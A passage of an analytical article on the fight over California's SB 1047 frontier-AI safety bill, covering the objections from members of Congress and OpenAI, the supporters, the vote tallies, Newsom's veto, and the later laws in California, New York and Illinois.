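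Pelosi's statement came within days, after the amendments were public. She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and mentioned the concerns of Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, according to TechCrunch's *Nancy Pelosi criticizes California AI bill as ‘ill-informed’*. Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported that she wanted California to lead in AI while protecting consumers, data and intellectual property, and thought SB 1047 would be "more harmful than helpful". Her criticism was too general for any particular amendment to address. It mattered mainly because one of the most influential Democrats in the country was publicly opposing a Democratic bill from her own city.

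Politico reported that Wiener might one day run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat, which suggested a personal motive. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* quotes Pelosi as saying that her position "has nothing to do with elections". The electoral motive isn't needed to explain her position, because eight of her colleagues had already opposed the bill.

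### The letter to Speaker Rivas

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) addressed the amendments in a letter to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas on 19 August. They said Wiener had made "great improvements", praised the new public reporting requirements, and supported the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. But they still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill" and asked the Legislature not to pass it in its current form.

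This challenge was more serious than the earlier letters because it addressed the amended text. Lofgren and Eshoo argued that the bill would do little to stop anyone from making a biological or chemical weapon, because if California restricted the release of a dangerous open model, someone could release it in another state and Californians could download it. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make such weapons.

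The argument holds for developers with no business in California, including many foreign ones, but not for a large American company that sells to Californians. On Wiener's reading of the bill, such a company would have had to comply wherever it released the model. Controls on physical tools would have been useful too, but they would do nothing about cyberattacks, which the bill also covered.

Lofgren and Eshoo feared that the law would entrench large AI companies, because if only a few had to comply, those few might gain influence over the regulator. The enrolled bill partly guarded against this by barring members of the Board of Frontier Models from having a financial interest in a company the board regulated, though it reserved one of the nine seats for a member of the AI industry. Lofgren and Eshoo also wanted small firms to have a way to comply with the same requirements as large ones.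 This is an odd request, since firms below the thresholds had no developer duties.

Their remaining argument was that states should defer to Congress on AI because it affected the whole country and would need international agreements, although they had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal preemption (Congress overriding state law). Pelosi did not object to state technology laws in general either. In 2018 she had praised Wiener's "great leadership" on a California net neutrality bill, according to the Office of Nancy Pelosi's *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill* (2018).

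In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi replied for Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, that members of Congress who disliked state action could pass a federal law to override it. The enrolled bill explicitly gave way wherever federal law preempted it, so it would have given California some rules without preventing Congress from replacing them.

### OpenAI's letter

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on 21 August, the same day Amodei wrote to Newsom. He was clearly addressing the amended bill, because he described enforcement by the Attorney General and a Board of Frontier Models within the Government Operations Agency, and didn't mention the abolished Frontier Model Division. But OpenAI (2024) relied on Lofgren's letter of 7 August, which predated the amendments, for the risk that companies would leave California.

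Kwon mainly argued that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. He said that states competing for the same scarce specialists would spread that expertise too thin. He also warned that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and weaken the United States against China.

The concern about specialists was reasonable, though removing the Frontier Model Division had reduced it. The national security argument was weaker than it sounds, because SB 1047 did not stop federal agencies from testing models or setting rules, and it exempted products where its requirements would strictly conflict with a federal contract. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported Wiener's reply that making companies test their models thoroughly would strengthen national security.

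If other states had passed conflicting laws, the patchwork would have been a real burden on companies. But Kwon was happy for states to legislate on deepfakes and bias in hiring, where differing laws would also burden them. OpenAI was therefore objecting specifically to state regulation of frontier models, the kind that would have applied to it most directly.

Kwon predicted that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He did not explain why they would leave when the law would still apply to any company doing business in the state.

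Wiener said that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly right, because although Kwon objected in the letter to a state being in charge of the safety protocols and the board, he did not criticise their content. But Wiener overstated OpenAI's support when he said it had acknowledged the core provisions as "reasonable and implementable". Kwon had only supported the bill's safety goal and "the intent behind some of its provisions".

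Wiener agreed that Congress should ideally handle the issue but doubted that it would. He added that by OpenAI's logic, California would never have passed its data privacy law. Kwon's examples of federal progress tend to support Wiener's doubt. Kwon cited voluntary commitments, an executive order, and bills to back the federal AI Safety Institute, widen access to research computing and fund AI education. As Kwon described them, none of the three bills would have required a developer to make a dangerous model safer before releasing it.

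### The reply from two former employees

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely, answered Kwon on 22 August. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they told Newsom and the Legislature's leaders that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by the company's opposition.

They argued that voluntary promises were not enough. They said OpenAI had broken its own safety procedures when it released GPT-4 in India, and had made departing staff sign away the right to criticize it or lose equity worth millions of dollars. They conceded that none of these incidents had caused a catastrophe, but they thought this was only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system.

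Under the amended bill, outsiders could have checked OpenAI's conduct against its published protocol, and the whistleblower rules would have barred a company from using such agreements to keep employees from warning the Attorney General. Saunders and Kokotajlo also described the weakened enforcement accurately, writing that a company could face consequences for misleading the public if this led to harm or an imminent threat.

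They called the prediction of an exodus "contrived" and noted that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the EU's AI Act without carrying it out. That precedent was less conclusive than they suggested, because the Act had been in force for only three weeks and Meta had already withheld a model from Europe, although withholding a model is much less drastic than leaving.

Saunders and Kokotajlo questioned OpenAI's good faith, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had repeatedly called for regulation and now opposed it. Altman had asked Congress, not California, to regulate, but a preference for federal regulation alone does not easily explain OpenAI's position. He had recommended that a government agency license advanced models, which would have been stricter than anything in SB 1047, while the federal measures in Kwon's letter were far weaker than licensing.

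### What the amendments could not fix

By the end of August, amendments had dealt with the complaints about perjury, the new regulator and the shutdown of other people's copies of a model. But they could not resolve the disagreement over whether developers should be responsible for what others do with their models. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and seven other groups told Newsom that the amendments "cannot alter the bill's fundamental problem". They objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

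Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, compared this to telling people never to produce raw materials that might go into something dangerous. But governments control dangerous materials before anyone misuses them, and Lofgren and Eshoo wanted more such controls for weapons. Taking the same approach to AI models is not unreasonable in principle.

The bill would have been harder on open models than on closed ones. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a user, but one that has published the weights cannot. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described Wiener's aim as encouraging precautions at the source without unduly burdening open development. Wiener could have fully met Li's objection only by exempting open models, whose safeguards are the easiest to remove.

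Some opponents wanted Congress to act instead, so no amendment could satisfy them. After the veto, Lofgren repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill*, 2024). Chris MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, then asked Pelosi and the members who had sought the veto to lead on the parts of SB 1047 they had praised. The group wanted Congress to start with whistleblower protections.

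## Who backed the amended bill, and what became of it?

Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed SB 1047 on 26 August 2024. The Assembly passed it 48–16 two days later, and the Senate approved the amended text 30–9 on 29 August. Newsom vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted some of its ideas, mostly in weaker forms.

### Musk's endorsement

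Musk announced his support on X, which he owns. He called the decision "a tough call" that would upset some people, but thought California "should probably pass" the bill. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill*, he added that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years. He did not discuss any provision, so it is unclear whether the August amendments mattered to him.

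Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024) quotes a second post in which Musk said the bill "affects us too" because most of xAI's team was in Palo Alto. He was probably right that it would affect xAI, which had raised $6 billion in May, 60 times the computing cost at which a model could come under the bill. But Wiener read the bill as applying to any company doing business in California, so the team's location would not have mattered.

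Musk's endorsement was unexpected partly because he and Wiener had clashed over a California law about whether schools tell parents of a change in their child's gender identity. Musk called backing Wiener's bill a "bitter pill".

Musk said his endorsement was consistent with a position he had held for 20 years. Business Insider agreed that he had long warned about the dangers of AI, but noted that this had not stopped him from trying to dominate the field.

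Rivalry with OpenAI is another possible motive for Musk's endorsement. *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) recounts that Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, fell out with Sam Altman and sued the company twice. Musk also posted his endorsement five days after OpenAI came out against the bill. But SB 1047 would have bound OpenAI and Musk's xAI on the same terms, so it would have given xAI little advantage. Musk may have enjoyed contradicting OpenAI, but his long-standing worry about AI better explains why he would accept new duties for his own company.

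### Supporters who had followed the bill more closely

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, also supported the amended bill. Hinton called for "legislation with real teeth" in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office. By then the August amendments had weakened the bill's enforcement by restricting fines before any harm occurred, though the bill could still have been costly for a developer after a disaster.

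Bengio argued that companies racing for market share could not be allowed to "grade their own homework" (Los Angeles Times, *AI safety bill passes California Legislature*, 2024). The bill would have partly prevented this. Developers would still have written their own protocols and chosen their own auditors, but the auditors would have had to be independent and follow state rules.

Ari Kagan, co-founder of the AI company Momentum, told lawmakers in July that they needed the bill to prevent an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl. LAist's *California’s big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's* reports that, after the amendments, he said removing the Frontier Model Division (FMD) had weakened the bill but he still supported it. His position was reasonable because the bill kept the duties to publish a protocol, undergo audits and take reasonable care.

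### Why the Assembly vote has several tallies

Assemblymember Steve Bennett, a Democrat, presented the bill on 28 August. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) places it between entries timed at 3:33 and 3:48 p.m., so the final debate and vote seem to have taken no more than 15 minutes. Devon Mathis, a Republican from Visalia, spoke in favor, saying the state needed guardrails to make sure developers were "responsible players".

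Four different results appeared within a day:

| Tally | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| 41–9 | LAist, Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times |
| 49–15 | Wiener's press release |
| 48–15 | CalMatters, the following day |
| 48–16 | The *Assembly Journal*, the official record |

A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-seat Assembly, so the vote was probably 41–9 when the presiding officer closed the roll. Ghaffary (2024) reported that figure for Bloomberg the same evening in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*.

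The total then grew because members who were absent for a roll call may add their votes later the same day, if nobody objects and the outcome stays the same (Micheli, 2022, *Vote Changes in the California Legislature*). Members may also change a vote they have already cast, on similar conditions. The California State Assembly recorded vote changes on several other bills that day but none on SB 1047, so it seems that 14 members added votes, seven on each side, and that nobody switched.

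This also accounts for the 48–15 count, which Longterm Wiki's *California's big AI regulation bill is headed to Gavin Newsom* gives in its copy of the CalMatters article. That count would have been correct just before the last "no" was added. Added votes cannot explain Wiener's 49–15, because they cannot take away a "yes". His count has the same total as the official result, 64, but one more "yes" and one fewer "no", so his office probably put one member on the wrong side.

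The late votes had no effect on the bill, but they made the opposition look stronger. The ratio of supporters to opponents fell from more than four to one, at 41–9, to three to one, at 48–16.

### How the parties voted

Democrats voted 46–7 for the bill, and Republicans voted 9–2 against it. Mathis and Marie Waldron were the two Republicans in favor. Wiener called the vote "bipartisan," which was true but generous. There is little sign that Musk, by then a prominent supporter of Donald Trump, persuaded Republicans.

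The Democrats in Congress had not persuaded many Democrats in the Assembly either. Lofgren and Eshoo had asked Speaker Robert Rivas not to pass the bill in its current form, but he voted for it, as did Buffy Wicks, who had received Anthropic's July letter. Evan Low, who represented part of Silicon Valley, was one of the seven Democrats who voted against it.

Another 15 members did not vote, according to FastDemocracy's log. A bill needs 41 votes to pass however many members take part, so not voting has the same practical effect as voting "no". Some of the 15 may have been absent.

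The Senate had passed the earlier version 32–1 in May, and on 29 August it accepted the Assembly's amendments 30–9. On balance, the bill lost two supporters and gained eight opponents, even though the amendments had made it less demanding for developers. Most of the new opponents had probably not voted in May, when at least seven of the 40 seats had no recorded vote.

*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the final vote as 29–9. The Senate is stricter than the Assembly about late votes, but Micheli notes that the Senate's two party leaders are allowed to add their votes afterwards. One of them may have supplied the thirtieth vote.

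### The employees' letter

On 9 September, the day the Legislature sent the bill to Newsom, current and former employees of leading AI companies published a statement supporting it. Both houses had already voted, so the statement was aimed at the governor, who had until the end of the month to decide.

Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* counted around 120 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. All of these companies except Anthropic opposed the bill. The best-known signatories were Hinton, formerly of Google, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI. xAI's head of legal, Rob Keele, also signed, which suggests that xAI took Musk's endorsement seriously.

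The signatories argued that the most powerful models might soon give more people access to biological weapons or enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They said it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards. This directly answered Lofgren's argument that the science of testing was too immature for the law to rely on. Their position was also consistent with the amended bill, which required reasonable care rather than proof that a model was safe.

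The signatories' expertise made their views on feasibility worth taking seriously, especially the views of those who still worked for a company that opposed the bill. But they were a small, self-selected group from companies with many thousands of employees, so the letter is poor evidence of what most AI workers thought. Some also stood to benefit from the bill's whistleblower protections, though that is a legitimate interest.

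Axios also reported that a group of academics, including the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, had called the bill a "solid step forward" the week before. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, had joined Pelosi and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in opposing it, so Newsom was hearing objections from prominent Democrats in Wiener's own city.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. His main objection in the veto message was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it did not take into account whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, and that it would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before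 acting, but wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about what AI systems can do.

The objection about size was accurate but limited. The Government Operations Agency (GovOps) could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but the bill would still not have covered a model that cost less than $100 million, however dangerous it was. The August amendments had narrowed the bill further by exempting anyone who spent $10 million or less on fine-tuning.

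But the obvious remedy, which Newsom did not propose, would have been to regulate more developers, including the start-ups and universities that Li and others wanted to protect. A cost threshold is a crude measure of danger, but it kept small companies out of the bill, and the most capable models at the time were also among the most expensive.

His complaint about high-risk settings was weaker. Whether a company uses a model to screen job applicants or to write recipes matters a great deal for a law about discrimination but much less for one about biological weapons, because a model may be able to help someone build such a weapon however its other customers use it.

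The amendments had won over some critics, but they did not address Newsom's objection to the bill's basic choice of which models to regulate. None of his main reasons for vetoing it concerned perjury, the Frontier Model Division or pre-harm enforcement, the subjects on which Wiener had conceded most.

The Legislature could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of each house, but did not. The bill had received 30 votes in the Senate, where an override needed 27, and 48 in the Assembly, where an override needed 54.

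### SB 53 and the 15-day deadline

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which Li helped lead. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the report's recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it has been in force since January 2026.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor". Companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a "frontier AI framework", the successor to the safety and security protocol (SSP). They must explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but the state sets no standard for how well they must do it. SB 53 has no duty of reasonable care, no shutdown requirement and no ban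 on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model.

This makes Newsom's main reason for the veto look less convincing. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and adds a revenue test for its main duties, so it too leaves out smaller developers. The state had instead changed how much it required of large developers.

Wiener cut SB 53 further before it passed. According to the committee, he removed the independent audits due to begin in 2030 and took contractors out of the whistleblower rules. He also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the full requirements, so the embarrassment of breaking the law may matter more than the fine.

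In one respect, though, SB 53 is stricter than the bill Newsom vetoed. It allows a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer publishes a false account of how it follows its own framework, without requiring proof of harm or imminent risk. The amended SB 1047 generally ruled out a civil penalty for such a false account if no harm resulted. On this point SB 53 is closer to Anthropic's July 2024 proposal than the August amendments were.

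If a weak safety plan contributed to a disaster, a court applying SB 1047 would have considered the plan's quality when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. SB 53 leaves victims to rely on existing liability law.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as Anthropic had requested for SB 1047, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But it defines incidents more narrowly than SB 1047 did. The theft of a model's weights counts only once it results in death or bodily injury, whereas SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That would have given the state a chance to act before anyone used the stolen model.

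### New York's RAISE Act

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025. The version the legislature passed in June was closer to SB 1047. It banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

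| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main financial threshold | $100 million of compute for one model | $500 million of annual revenue | $500 million of annual revenue |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
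| Fines without harm or imminent risk | Generally no | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | No | No |

New York's 72-hour deadline is the same as the one in SB 1047, but its definition of an incident is much like the one in California's law. Developers therefore have to report sooner than in California, though not necessarily about the thefts and near misses that SB 1047 would have covered.

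New York also revived the idea of a dedicated regulator, which Wiener had given up in August 2024. The RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, to oversee compliance and publish annual reports on AI safety from 2028. The Frontier Model Division (FMD) would have had similar work and similar funding. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the New York law, so OpenAI could evidently accept a dedicated regulator when the duties it enforced were light enough.

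The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the state had opened registration for developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

State laws like these face federal opposition. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and the department set up a task force the next month. The department would have to persuade a court to block a state law, because the order does not itself repeal any.

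### Illinois and the return of audits

Independent audits were Amodei's largest remaining worry about SB 1047. In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028, two years after SB 1047 would have required them in California.
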